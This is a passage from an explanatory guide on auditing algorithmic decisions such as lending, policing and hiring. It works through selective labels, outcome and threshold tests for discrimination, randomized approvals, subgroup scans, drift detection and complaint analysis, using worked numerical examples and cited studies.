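Suppose the lender has ten branches, and each approves 50% of group A's business loans and 35% of group B's. If each branch gets 400 applicants a year from group A and 100 from group B, it has about a 77% chance of showing a significant gap, so about two of the ten would seem to have no problem. If the reviewer also splits the year into quarters, there are 40 results, each with only 25 applicants from group B, and about 11 would be significant. The reviewer might blame those branches, although all ten behave the same way.

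Small units also produce false alarms. Even if every applicant in both groups had a 50% chance of approval, group B's ratio would fall below four-fifths by chance in about seven of the 40 results. A significance test would remove most of these false alarms, and the Benjamini-Hochberg correction would remove more, but both would also make real gaps harder to detect.

Averaging the gaps across branches, with more weight given to larger branches, can recover some certainty. Unlike pooling the applicants, this keeps differences between branches from distorting the result. The average should cover only one kind of decision, because gaps for small loans and business loans could again cancel out. Another option is to wait for more data. Where numbers are too small to be reliable, the US guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) point to evidence from a longer period, which works as long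 as the system hasn't changed over that period.

The list of expected effects should specify the units as well as the measures. Otherwise a lender could hide a gap by pooling its cases, or a critic could keep splitting them until one appeared. The reviewer should also report how many units were too small to test. A gap found in an unlisted unit is still worth following up, ideally by checking whether it reappears in the next year's log.

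## Judging decisions when refused people have no outcome

Of the 2,000 people in group A who got a business loan, 160 defaulted, and of the 350 in group B, 14 did. The log can't show how many of the 2,650 business applicants whom the lender refused would have defaulted, because they never had a loan to repay. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where a "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, a 2022 paper, gives the example of tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. A court can check those predictions only for defendants whom a judge released.

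If all 650 refused applicants in group B would have repaid, 14 of the group's 1,000 applicants (1.4%) were bad risks. If all 650 would have defaulted, 664 (66.4%) were. For group A the range is 4% to 54%, so we can't tell from the log alone which group is the better risk. A longer log with the same approval and default rates would give the same ranges. The share of group B's good applicants whom the lender refused is also uncertain, and could be anything from zero to 66% (650 out of 986).

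Refused applicants may be more likely to default than approved applicants who look the same in the log. For example, a loan officer may have refused an applicant after hearing that the applicant's main customer was closing down. If the log doesn't record that conversation, a reviewer who estimates the applicant's risk from similar people who got loans will greatly underestimate it.

Leaving refused people out of the analysis is no better. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equal results among approved people don't guarantee equal results in the whole population. One common measure of fairness, the share of creditworthy people in each group who get a loan, becomes useless because among approved people it is 100% for every group, however unfair the lender was.

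### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed a way to use the outcomes a lender has. He argued that if the lender applies one standard to everybody, borrowers from different groups should repay equally often, even if one group is less creditworthy overall. If that group's borrowers repay more often than others, the lender has probably approved only the group's strongest applicants.

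The lender's business borrowers defaulted 8% of the time in group A and 4% in group B. A z-test gives a statistic of about 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. By Becker's reasoning, group B faced a stricter standard. An advantage of comparing default rates is that reviewers don't need to know everything the loan officers knew, as they would to compare the approval rates of similar applicants.

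A double standard is possible even though the log shows the same threshold of 0.85 for both groups. If the model underestimates how often group B repays, someone in that group with a 90% chance of repaying might score 0.84 and be refused. Officers' overrides could have the same effect.

### Why the averages can mislead

Becker's argument concerns borrowers who only just got a loan, but the default rates average over all borrowers, including those whose approval was never in doubt. The table shows hypothetical applicants who would produce exactly the lender's figures under a single accurate threshold of 85%.

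| True chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 85% (refused) | 2,000 | 650 |
| 86% (approved) | 1,000 | 58 |
| 98% (approved) | 1,000 | 292 |
| Expected defaults among approved | 160 (8%) | 14 (4%) |

In this table, the lender holds both groups to the same standard. Group B's borrowers default less often only because few of them are close to the threshold. This problem, called infra-marginality, can also hide discrimination. If group B had many borderline borrowers, its default rate could match group A's even though the lender held group B to a higher standard.

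*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with an example about police searches. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, such as drugs or weapons, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence.

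### Estimating the thresholds

Simoiu and colleagues responded with the threshold test, which estimates the standards officers apply. It assumes that an officer judges how likely a stopped driver is to have contraband, and searches if that chance reaches a threshold. The threshold can differ by race and by police department. The test uses a statistical model to find the thresholds and spreads of risk among drivers that best fit the recorded search rates and success rates.

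Each combination of race and department has three unknowns: the average risk, how much risk varies, and the threshold. But the data provide only two numbers for each combination, the search rate and the success rate. To close this gap, the researchers assumed that the average and the variation each combine an effect of race with an effect of department. For four racial groups and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns to estimate from 800 recorded rates.

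They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Officers apparently searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half as much suspicion as white drivers. The success rates alone would suggest only a small difference for Black drivers. They would also suggest bias against Asian drivers, though officers' estimated threshold for searching them is close to the one for white drivers.

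If the threshold test is right, the outcome test got the direction of bias wrong in Raleigh. Officers found contraband on 16% of the Black drivers they searched and 13% of the white drivers, which looks like bias against white drivers. But the threshold test estimated that officers would search a Black driver if the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, compared with 9% for a white driver. A likely explanation is that officers more often saw suspected contraband before searching Black drivers, which raised the success rate of those searches.

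The threshold test depends heavily on its assumptions about how risk varies, and it would be a poor fit for the lender. With only two groups, there are two more unknowns than recorded rates, however many branches the lender has. The reviewer's prior assumptions would have to make up for the missing information.

### Combining approvals with repayments

Gaebler and Goel (2025) proposed a much simpler fix in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*. Their robust outcome test indicates discrimination against a group only if the group gets loans less often and its borrowers repay more often. A reviewer needs only the approval and repayment rates for each group.

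The test assumes the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that as applicants' chance of repaying increases, the share of them who belong to group B either only falls or only rises. The chance of repaying here is the best estimate anyone could make from what the lender knew. The assumption tends to be roughly true when good and bad risks are about equally hard to tell apart in both groups.

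Under that assumption, Gaebler and Goel prove that the test can't give a false positive, apart from sampling error. Suppose the lender did not set a higher bar for group B. If group B's applicants are the better risks, their approval rate will be at least as high as group A's. If they are the worse risks, those who get loans will repay no more often than group A's borrowers. Group B can't have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate in either case, so a lender with both results must have set a higher bar for group B.

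The imaginary applicants in the earlier table violate the assumption. Group B's share falls and then rises, from 25% of the people below the threshold to 5% of those with an 86% chance of repaying and 23% of those with a 98% chance. Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint has a similar example, in which a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The lender approves 50% of one group, whose borrowers repay 62% of the time, and 38% of the other, whose borrowers repay 67% of the time. The robust test would wrongly indicate discrimination in this example.

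To see how often this happens, Gaebler and Goel estimated the spread of risk among loan applicants, criminal defendants, pedestrians stopped by police and law-school applicants. The assumption held approximately in all four datasets. They then simulated decisions with thresholds across the scale, with and without discrimination. When the robust test was conclusive, it was almost always right, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-maker had favoured. This is good evidence, but in lending they had repayment records only for people who got loans, so selective labels also affect their check of the assumption there.

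The robust test is inconclusive when one group is both approved more often and repays more often. This is common when the groups differ greatly in risk, as the law-school applicants did, because the lower-risk group can do better on both measures even if it is held to a somewhat higher standard. An inconclusive result is therefore not evidence of equal treatment.

Gaebler and Goel also examined 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. Being searched is a burden, so discrimination here means that police search one group more often than another, but a smaller share of those searches find anything. The robust test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. The ordinary test suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people compared with Black people, which conflicts with most earlier research.

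Under the robust test, group B faced a higher bar for the lender's business loans, because it had a lower approval rate (35% against 50%) and a higher repayment rate (96% against 92%). This holds unless group B's applicants are split between very good and very bad risks in something like the way the table shows. If the reviewer had pooled business loans with small loans, group B would have had the higher approval rate, and the test could not have found discrimination against it. The test doesn't measure how much higher the bar was. It also doesn't show that anyone intended it, since a model that underestimates group B's repayment would produce the same figures.

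### Approving some people at random

The most direct way to learn about refused applicants is to lend to some of them. The lender could approve a random sample of people who score between 0.80 and 0.85. The applicant in entry 01873, who scored 0.81, would be eligible for the sample.

Suppose 100 applicants who scored just below the threshold get loans and nine default. The 95% confidence interval for the default rate is about 5% to 16%, whereas the model predicts between 15% and 20% for people with these scores. The model seems to overestimate the risk just below the threshold. If one bad loan costs as much as 5.7 good ones earn, these loans would have made money, because there were about ten good loans for each bad one. If each loan was for $3,000, the nine defaults would cost at most $27,000 in unpaid principal, less the interest paid by the other 91 borrowers.

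This method assumes very little, but its result applies only to people in the sampled range, not to applicants who score 0.40. To compare the groups, the reviewer would need a sample from each, and 100 people per group may be too few. If 15 of 100 defaulted in one group and 9 of 100 in the other, z would be only about 1.3.

In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) describe a South African lender whose loan officers divided rejected applicants into marginal cases and the "egregiously" uncreditworthy, who were ineligible. The office computer then randomly selected some of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve. The sample had 787 people, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that runs such trials. The extra loans seem to have been profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary ones.

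The officers followed the instruction to approve in only 53% of cases, partly because the lender's pay scheme rewarded caution. This makes the default rate weaker evidence, because if officers pick which of the randomly chosen applicants get a loan, outcomes are again missing for the people they trust least. A lender that wants to measure its own mistakes has to make the random approvals binding, or at least record every exception.

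### Using differences between loan officers

A lender that assigns applicants to officers more or less at random has run a rough experiment without meaning to, because some applicants get a lenient officer and others a strict one. Suppose each officer sees 1,000 applicants. The strict one approves 500, of whom 40 default, and the lenient one approves 600, of whom 55 default. The extra 100 approvals led to 15 extra defaults, so applicants at the margin default about 15% of the time. Repeating this calculation for each group gives the comparison Becker wanted.

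The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- Chance, or something close to it, decides which officer gets which applicant.
- The lenient officer would approve everyone whom the strict one approves, an assumption called monotonicity.
- Officers affect repayment only by approving or refusing, and not by offering different terms, for example.

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues used this method in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021) to study a high-cost British lender that assigned first-time applicants to loan examiners by blind rotation. The examiners couldn't change the amount or the interest rate, which makes the third assumption more plausible. Marginal immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more in long-run profit than marginal applicants born in Britain, nearly four times as much. Marginal older applicants earned the lender £347 more than marginal younger ones. They found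 no such gap between women and men.

When the researchers used short-run default as the outcome, the bias against immigrants and older people disappeared. The lender judged its examiners on short-run default, and they seem to have done what it rewarded. But people with irregular incomes may miss early payments and still be good customers over time. The invented lender's list of expected effects also includes a short-run measure, the share of loans three months behind within a year. A reviewer who relies on that measure alone could miss a similar bias.

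The invented lender can't use the method on past decisions because its log doesn't record which officer made them. Even with that field, the reviewer would learn nothing about people every officer refuses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a 2018 paper, argues that this is a general weakness of statistical corrections for missing outcomes. These corrections usually require everyone to have had some chance of approval, which is rarely true when experts agree about the clear cases.

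### Looking near the threshold and in outside records

A cheaper option is to compare borrowers who only just passed. If members of group B with scores from 0.85 to 0.87 default less often than members of group A with the same scores, the threshold is probably stricter for group B in practice. This comparison largely avoids infra-marginality, provided that people within the narrow band are similar in risk and officers haven't changed which of them got loans. But the band contains few borrowers, and only 14 of group B's business borrowers defaulted across all scores.

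To extend the comparison below the threshold, the reviewer needs outcomes from another source. A credit bureau may have records of whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. But applicants who found another lender are probably better risks than those who didn't, and if the other loan was more expensive, it was also harder to repay.

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) combines both approaches in a study of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. It examines the 10,416 papers with scores nearest the acceptance threshold between 2019 and 2025. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, the conference accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was largest where a public preprint could have revealed the authors' names.

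Rejected papers often appear elsewhere, so the researchers could trace about 70% of them and count their citations. If the less prestigious authors had faced a higher bar, their papers should have received more citations than other papers with the same scores. Instead, both their accepted and their rejected papers received fewer. Across 27 planned comparisons, the study found no case where a gap in acceptance came with signs of a higher bar. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that this does not rule out bias at the conference. Papers from famous institutions attract citations for reasons other than quality, and decision-makers may have used an author's institution to guess how good a paper was, which double-blind review is supposed to prevent.

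The tracing was also biased, succeeding for 70% of the papers rejected in 2025 from one prestige group and 60% from the other. Under the researchers' worst and best assumptions about the untraced papers, the citation gap among rejected papers could range from −0.42 to +0.30, so it might even favour the less prestigious authors.

### Filling gaps and setting bounds

Lenders have long used reject inference, which uses the records of approved applicants to predict how refused ones would have repaid. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, a 2026 paper, cites a test by Crook and Banasik, who found that the correction needed for this prediction works only under narrow conditions.

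*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows how such predictions distort a comparison between groups:

Apparent gap = true gap + (refusal rate of B × error in B) − (refusal rate of A × error in A)

Here the gap is group B's repayment rate among all applicants minus group A's, and "error" is how far the predictions overstate repayment among refused people. If they overstate it by ten points in both groups, the distortion is 0.65 × 0.10 − 0.50 × 0.10, or 1.5 points in group B's favour. The equal errors don't cancel out because the lender refuses 65% of group B and 50% of group A.

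Bounds are a more cautious choice. The range from 1.4% to 66.4% requires no assumptions about the refused applicants, and each added assumption narrows it. If the reviewer assumes that refused applicants in group B would have defaulted at a rate between 4%, the rate among approved applicants, and 40%, the default rate for the whole group would lie between 4% and 27.4%. The report should state both assumptions so that a reader who doubts the 40% can substitute another figure.

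*Hidden Tails*, a November 2026 paper, addresses the related problem of how bad the worst losses could be when some outcomes are missing. It ranks the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty observing each one would remove, relative to its cost. A lender could use the same idea to decide whom to include in a random sample.

Missing outcomes also matter when a reviewer asks whether a fairer system was available. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine this problem for systems that make yes-or-no decisions. In some cases they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap in approval rates, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. That would be strong evidence that a less discriminatory alternative existed. To map the best available trade-offs exactly, they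 assume that people with the same recorded inputs have the same prospects whether or not the system approved them. The lender's reviewer could hardly make that assumption if officers act on unrecorded information they hear over the phone. The draft is preliminary and does not yet include real applications.

### When a random decision could be dangerous

The case for random approval is strongest when the loan is small and the applicant wants it. The lender should still exclude people whose total debt payments would exceed 40% of their income, since such loans are on its own list of outcomes it must prevent. It should also use randomization only to turn refusals into approvals, because refusing a good applicant at random would harm that person to learn something the lender can already learn from ordinary approvals.

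A loan can still hurt the borrower. The South African loans cost 200% a year. Karlan and Zinman found that borrowers were more likely to keep their jobs and less likely to go hungry, but also had more stress and depression. A later summary by J-PAL, a research centre on poverty, also reports more stress but fewer symptoms of depression among men. The lender did not tell applicants that chance played a part in the decision. Telling them might have changed who accepted, but it would have given them better grounds for deciding whether to take on the debt.

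Random release of defendants is much harder to defend, because a victim of a later crime never agreed to the experiment. Random hiring of pilots is hard to defend for the same reason. Judges already differ in how strict they are, so a reviewer can often learn from those differences without adding any risk. Detention harms people who would have been safe to release, so not experimenting also does harm, but that alone doesn't justify random release.

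The problem can be more extreme in medicine. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who seems unlikely to recover, and then nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, an August 2026 paper, relies on experts' judgements of what would have happened. This avoids experimenting on patients, but the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who made the original decision, and there is no record to check their judgements against.

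### Decisions that change the outcome

The lender's decision often changes an applicant's chance of repaying, which this section has so far treated as fixed. A high interest rate can push a borrower into default, and a phone call after the first missed payment can prevent one. If the lender watches group B's new customers more closely, their 4% default rate may partly reflect the extra attention, and a reviewer using the outcome test would mistake the effect of supervision for a stricter approval standard. The reviewer should check whether both groups received the same terms and follow-up. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a predictive system is a change of policy, and that researchers should judge it by its effects on people as well as by its accuracy.

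*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model repeatedly retrained only on approved cases can end up as far from the right model as its settings allow, even when its decisions don't affect anyone's behaviour. In the paper's example, a model approves only one of two kinds of people, so it gets no evidence about the other kind, and each round of training strengthens the rule that keeps them out.

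The proposed remedy is to keep refused people in the training data and assume the worst about their outcomes within a plausible range. The resulting model stays within a known distance of the one that complete data would produce, and that distance shrinks as the range narrows. In a simulated lending market, it performed almost as well as a model trained on everyone's outcomes. The lender would still need a plausible range for its refused applicants' outcomes, and approving a small number of applicants at random is one of the few ways to get it.

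## Looking for effects nobody thought to measure

A reviewer who checks only the list of expected effects can miss serious harm. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula that the Dutch student-grant agency used from 2012 to 2023 to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The formula used only type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, but it gave high scores more often to students with a non-European migration background. Nobody noticed for over ten years. The government has since apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

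The lender's list has five rows, so it leaves out most of what the lender's system does. A reviewer can search the log for other effects, but any large log contains striking patterns that arose by chance, and the reviewer has to separate those from the real effects.

### Scanning for unusual subgroups

A subgroup scan searches combinations of attributes, such as renters under 30 with small loans, for the one whose results differ most from what was expected. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) defines a subgroup as one or more values of each attribute. An attribute with five values allows 31 choices (2⁵ − 1), so four such attributes produce 31⁴, or about 920,000, subgroups.

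Their scan compares outcomes with a model's predictions. For the lender's borrowers, it would give each subgroup this score:

score = the highest value, over all q above 1, of [ln(q) × number of defaults − sum of ln(1 − p + qp)]

Here p is each borrower's predicted chance of default, and q is a number that multiplies the odds of default for everyone in the subgroup. Suppose the model gave each of the 200 borrowers in a subgroup a 10% chance of default, and 40 of them defaulted. The best-fitting q is 2.25, which raises 10% to 20%, and the score is 8.9. If 4 out of 20 borrowers had defaulted, q would be the same but the score would be 0.9, because a smaller subgroup provides weaker evidence.

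The scan avoids calculating all 920,000 scores by working on one attribute at a time. It holds the others fixed and finds the set of values with the highest score. A mathematical property of the score lets the scan rank the values and try only a handful of sets. It then moves to the next attribute and keeps cycling through the attributes until the score stops rising. This is fast but can miss the worst subgroup, so it makes sense to repeat the scan from different starting points.

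The highest of 920,000 scores will be large even if the model is perfect. To find out how large, the reviewer simulates outcomes as if every prediction were right, runs the same scan on the simulated log, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real log's top score is higher than 990 of the simulated top scores, a perfect model would produce a score that high only about 1% of the time.

Zhang and Neill tried the scan on 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. It found no significant error along racial lines. But defendants with more than five earlier offences reoffended more often than their scores implied (72% against a predicted 60%), and those with none reoffended less often (29% against 38%). After Zhang and Neill corrected for this, the scan found that the scores overestimated the risk of 202 women charged with minor offences, of whom 21% reoffended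 against a predicted 38%. That subgroup included only women with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. There is no obvious reason to group those scores, so the subgroup's boundaries are probably partly due to chance.

Even a search without a hypothesis involves choices. The later version of the scan described in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) requires the user to specify the event to examine, what to hold constant, which attributes to combine and the direction of the bias. The lender needs at least two scans, one for borrowers who default more or less often than predicted and one for applicants it refuses more often than others at the same risk. The first can cover only people who got loans.

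Holstege and colleagues searched the Dutch log with a method that doesn't require data on anyone's ethnicity. It splits the students into two clusters of similar students, then keeps splitting the cluster in which the risk ratings vary most, stopping when a split would make the clusters too small. In the 2014 log, this produced three clusters, one of which contained mainly vocational students, many of whom lived near their parents. The formula rated about half of the students in this cluster high-risk. Using totals from the national statistics office, the researchers estimated that 41% of the cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

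This was an easy test because the formula calculated its ratings from the same three characteristics that the method used to form the clusters, so some clusters were almost bound to have more high ratings than others. The search was useful because it identified students worth asking about, but only the outside statistics showed what many of them had in common.

### Searching one half and confirming in the other

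If a reviewer tests 200 subgroups at the 5% level, about 10 will look significant even if the system treats everyone alike. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of cancer drugs, warns by the same calculation that about four of its 79 tests could be false alarms.

The simplest safeguard is to search one half of the log and test the findings on the other. The lender would divide its 14,000 applications at random, search 7,000 as freely as it likes, and write down the few most worrying findings. It would then test only those on the other 7,000. If it tests five findings at a 1% significance level each, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. All of a person's applications should go into the same half, but the lender can't ensure this until it records an identifier for each person.

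Holstege and colleagues searched 80% of their data and kept 20% for confirmation. In the remaining 20%, the formula rated 49% of the suspicious cluster high-risk, compared with 14% of other students. They also simulated 1,000 datasets with no real differences between clusters. The clusters still seemed to differ in the data the method had searched, but not in fresh data.

The reviewer should report the size of the effect in the second half of the data. A search picks out subgroups whose results were bad partly by chance, so the effect measured in the first half tends to be too large. When Zhang and Neill held back half of several datasets, the errors they had found in the first half went in the same direction in the held-back half but were smaller.

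Splitting the log makes small subgroups harder to assess, since a subgroup of 40 people leaves only about 20 in each half. It also doesn't protect against faults in the log, because both halves share them.

Finding no unexpected effects is reassuring only if the search could have detected them. To check this, a colleague can plant an effect in a copy of the log, for example by changing one in five approvals to refusals for renters over 60, and see whether the reviewer finds it. Repeating the test with weaker effects shows how large an effect must be for the reviewer to be likely to find it.

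Zhang and Neill planted errors in 100 records of artificial data, multiplying the odds of the outcome by about 4.5. When they spread the errors over several related combinations of attributes, their scan found them about 60% of the time, against about 25% for lasso, a common regression method. Lasso did better when all the errors were in one combination of two or three attributes. A reviewer who can run both methods should therefore do so.

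### Finding the date of a change

Rao and colleagues list detecting drift, a gradual or sudden change in how a system behaves, among the unsolved challenges of monitoring. But well-established methods exist for detecting drift in a simple rate, such as the share of cases refused.

Suppose an insurer decides 200 claims a week and normally refuses 20% of them, or 40, but the rate then rises to 25%, or 50. The weekly count normally varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5.7 (√(200 × 0.2 × 0.8)), so a single week with 50 refusals wouldn't be alarming. After four weeks there are 40 extra refusals, which is 3.5 times the four-week standard deviation of 11.3 and unlikely to be chance.

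A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, uses this fact. Each week the reviewer adds the actual count minus the normal count to a running total. The total fluctuates around zero while nothing changes, and climbs by about 10 a week after the rate goes up. The bend in the line shows roughly when the change happened.

If the reviewer has no normal rate to compare against, they can try every possible date, compare the rate before it with the rate after it, and keep the date with the largest z. Trying many dates raises the chance of a false alarm, so the usual cut-off of 2 is too low. The reviewer can find a better cut-off by shuffling the cases into random order many times and noting the largest z each time. For a year of data, this cut-off is usually around 3.

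Next, the reviewer compares the date with a list of everything that changed around then. For the lender, the list would include new model versions, the change request that added length of relationship, new thresholds, redesigned forms, advertising campaigns and rises in interest rates. The estimated date can easily be two or three weeks off, so if the insurer released a new model one week and a new claim form two weeks later, the reviewer can't tell from the date alone which of them mattered.

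The reviewer can compare the affected cases with cases that the release didn't affect. If refusals rose just as much for a type of claim the model doesn't handle, the new model probably isn't the cause. The reviewer should also check whether the mix of claims changed and whether the software started recording refusals differently.

### Comparing complaints

People who are unhappy with a decision often describe problems that no field in the log records. One way to find patterns in their complaints is the proportional reporting ratio, which drug regulators use to find side effects. It takes the share of complaints about one thing that are of a certain type and divides it by the same share for everything else.

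Imagine a large bank that lets a model decide some applications and leaves others to staff. It receives 500 complaints about the model's decisions, and 40 of them are from people who say the bank confused them with someone else. Of 5,000 complaints about staff decisions, 50 are of this type.

Proportional reporting ratio = (40 / 500) / (50 / 5,000) = 8% / 1% = 8

Drug-safety researchers often treat a result as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and 4 is roughly the 5% significance level. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, uses this rule and adds the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The bank's chi-squared is about 138, far above 4, so mistaken identity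 counts as a signal.

The ratio of 8 compares mistaken identity's share of complaints about the model with its share of complaints about staff, so it doesn't show that the model confuses people eight times as often. Suppose the model decided 50,000 applications and staff decided 100,000. Complaints of mistaken identity would then be only 1.6 times as frequent for the model, at 8 per 10,000 decisions compared with 5 per 10,000 for staff. The ratio is much higher because people complain far more about staff in general, perhaps about rudeness or long waits, so mistaken identity is a small share of those complaints.

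*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of the method in medicine, warns that some studies misuse disproportionality ratios to infer causes or to calculate how common a side effect is. It recommends combining the ratios with a careful reading of individual reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that raw counts of AI incidents can't distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one. A bank can account for how much its model was used because its log shows how many decisions the model made, whereas drug regulators may not know how many people took a drug.

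Complaints can also reveal which people a system harms. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who used the system. Group B makes up 29% of the lender's applicants. If it sent half of the complaints, it would be overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. Some groups complain more readily than others, so Dai and colleagues divide this factor by the most that the reviewer thinks the difference in readiness could be:

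Group's rate of harm / average rate of harm ≥ overrepresentation / greatest plausible overreporting

If group B's complaint rate is 1.75 times the average, and its members file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average applicant, then its rate of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The reviewer can't determine the 1.25 from the complaints, so the report should state it as an assumption.

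Dai and colleagues designed their tests to be checked after every new complaint without accumulating false alarms. They tried them on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. Among 29 groups defined by age and sex, the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 111 reports, which would have raised an alarm between February 22 and April 20. This is impressive, although the researchers already knew which illness to look for.

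They also simulated complaints from people whom three large US mortgage lenders had refused in 2019, and divided these people into 115 groups. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy level of debt. At its most sensitive setting, one test raised an alarm after about 400 to 640 complaints on average, and the groups it flagged suffered harmful refusals about 65% to 70% more often than average. The results were worse when the simulated people with the weakest finances complained most. In one such case, the quickest test flagged groups whose rate of harmful refusals was on average only 5% above normal.

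### Reading a sample of cases

The other searches use fields that somebody decided to record, but a person reading whole files can also notice effects that no field records. If a problem affects 2% of cases, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one affected case (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰).

Suppose a reviewer reads 150 of the lender's applications and finds three people who had just come back from parental leave. The payroll software had reset their time in the job to zero, and the model had scored them lower as a result. No subgroup scan would have found them, because the log has no field for leave. Three out of 150 is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 5.7%, so the problem could affect anywhere from 60 to 800 of the year's 14,000 applicants. The reviewer can now try to count them all, for example by searching for applicants whose employer stayed the same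 while their time in the job fell.

Appealed and overridden decisions are more likely to contain mistakes than randomly sampled ones, since somebody has already objected to them. But people who appeal tend to have the time and confidence to do so, and officers override only the errors they recognise. Reviewers can therefore use the random sample to estimate how common a problem is, and the appeals and overrides to understand it. They are less likely to find fault only where they expect it if the files are mixed and the source of each is hidden. Language models can do some of the reading, particularly for agents, whose records may run to thousands of pages.

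### People whom every employer rejects

Some effects appear only when a reviewer links the decisions made about the same person. Bommasani and colleagues found an example in the log of pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on online games. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, the models recommended rejecting about 10% for all four. Each of those decisions may look normal, and no employer could see the pattern in its own records.

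Some people will be unlucky four times in a row, so the 10% needs a baseline. If each position rejects 40% of its applicants, and one rejection makes another no more likely, the share who fail everywhere is:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.026, or 2.6%

This is only an illustration. Bommasani and colleagues multiplied together the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, then averaged the results over all applicants to get a baseline. The observed rate of being rejected everywhere was above this baseline for every number of applications. Even among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, though that is only about 20 people.

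One reason is that pymetrics doesn't ask people to play the games again for 330 days, so someone who plays badly takes the same results to every employer in that time. Also, 42 of the models served more than one company, and a second application to the same model gets the same score. But few applicants encountered the same model at two employers, so similarities between different models must explain most of the pattern.

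For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which other researchers had sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies.

| Applications per person | Made-up applicants | Share rejected everywhere if decisions are independent | Share actually rejected everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |

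At four applications, the actual rate is far above the 10% in the pymetrics log, mainly because these companies called back only about a quarter of applicants. Over the whole experiment, the results fit the baseline well. Stanford HAI concludes in its summary that people may be more likely to be shut out when one provider dominates hiring in an industry.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters wrote the applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. If half of all applicants face a 70% chance of rejection everywhere and the other half face 10%, the average is still 40%, but 12% of people will be rejected all four times. Human recruiters who agreed about which applicants were weak would produce the same excess, but an experiment with applications of similar appeal can't show this.

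People's behaviour could also raise the figure. Someone who finds a job usually stops applying, so those who reach a fourth application have probably had more rejections than most. In the extreme case where everyone stopped after their first recommendation, 40% of those who made four applications would be rejected all four times, even if the decisions were independent.

A simulation avoids that second problem. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through all its usable models, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody was a poor match for all of them. The researchers then simulated each person applying to models chosen at random from those that had assessed similar applicants. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with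 10 if the decisions had been independent.

This is good evidence that the models tend to reject the same people. It doesn't show whether those people would have done the jobs badly, because the researchers had no measure of applicants' ability or of how well the models predict it. An employer could find out by hiring some of them, as a lender can approve a few applicants below its threshold. Even if the models are right on average, a mistake about one person harms that person more when every employer's model repeats it.

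### Effects that leave no entry

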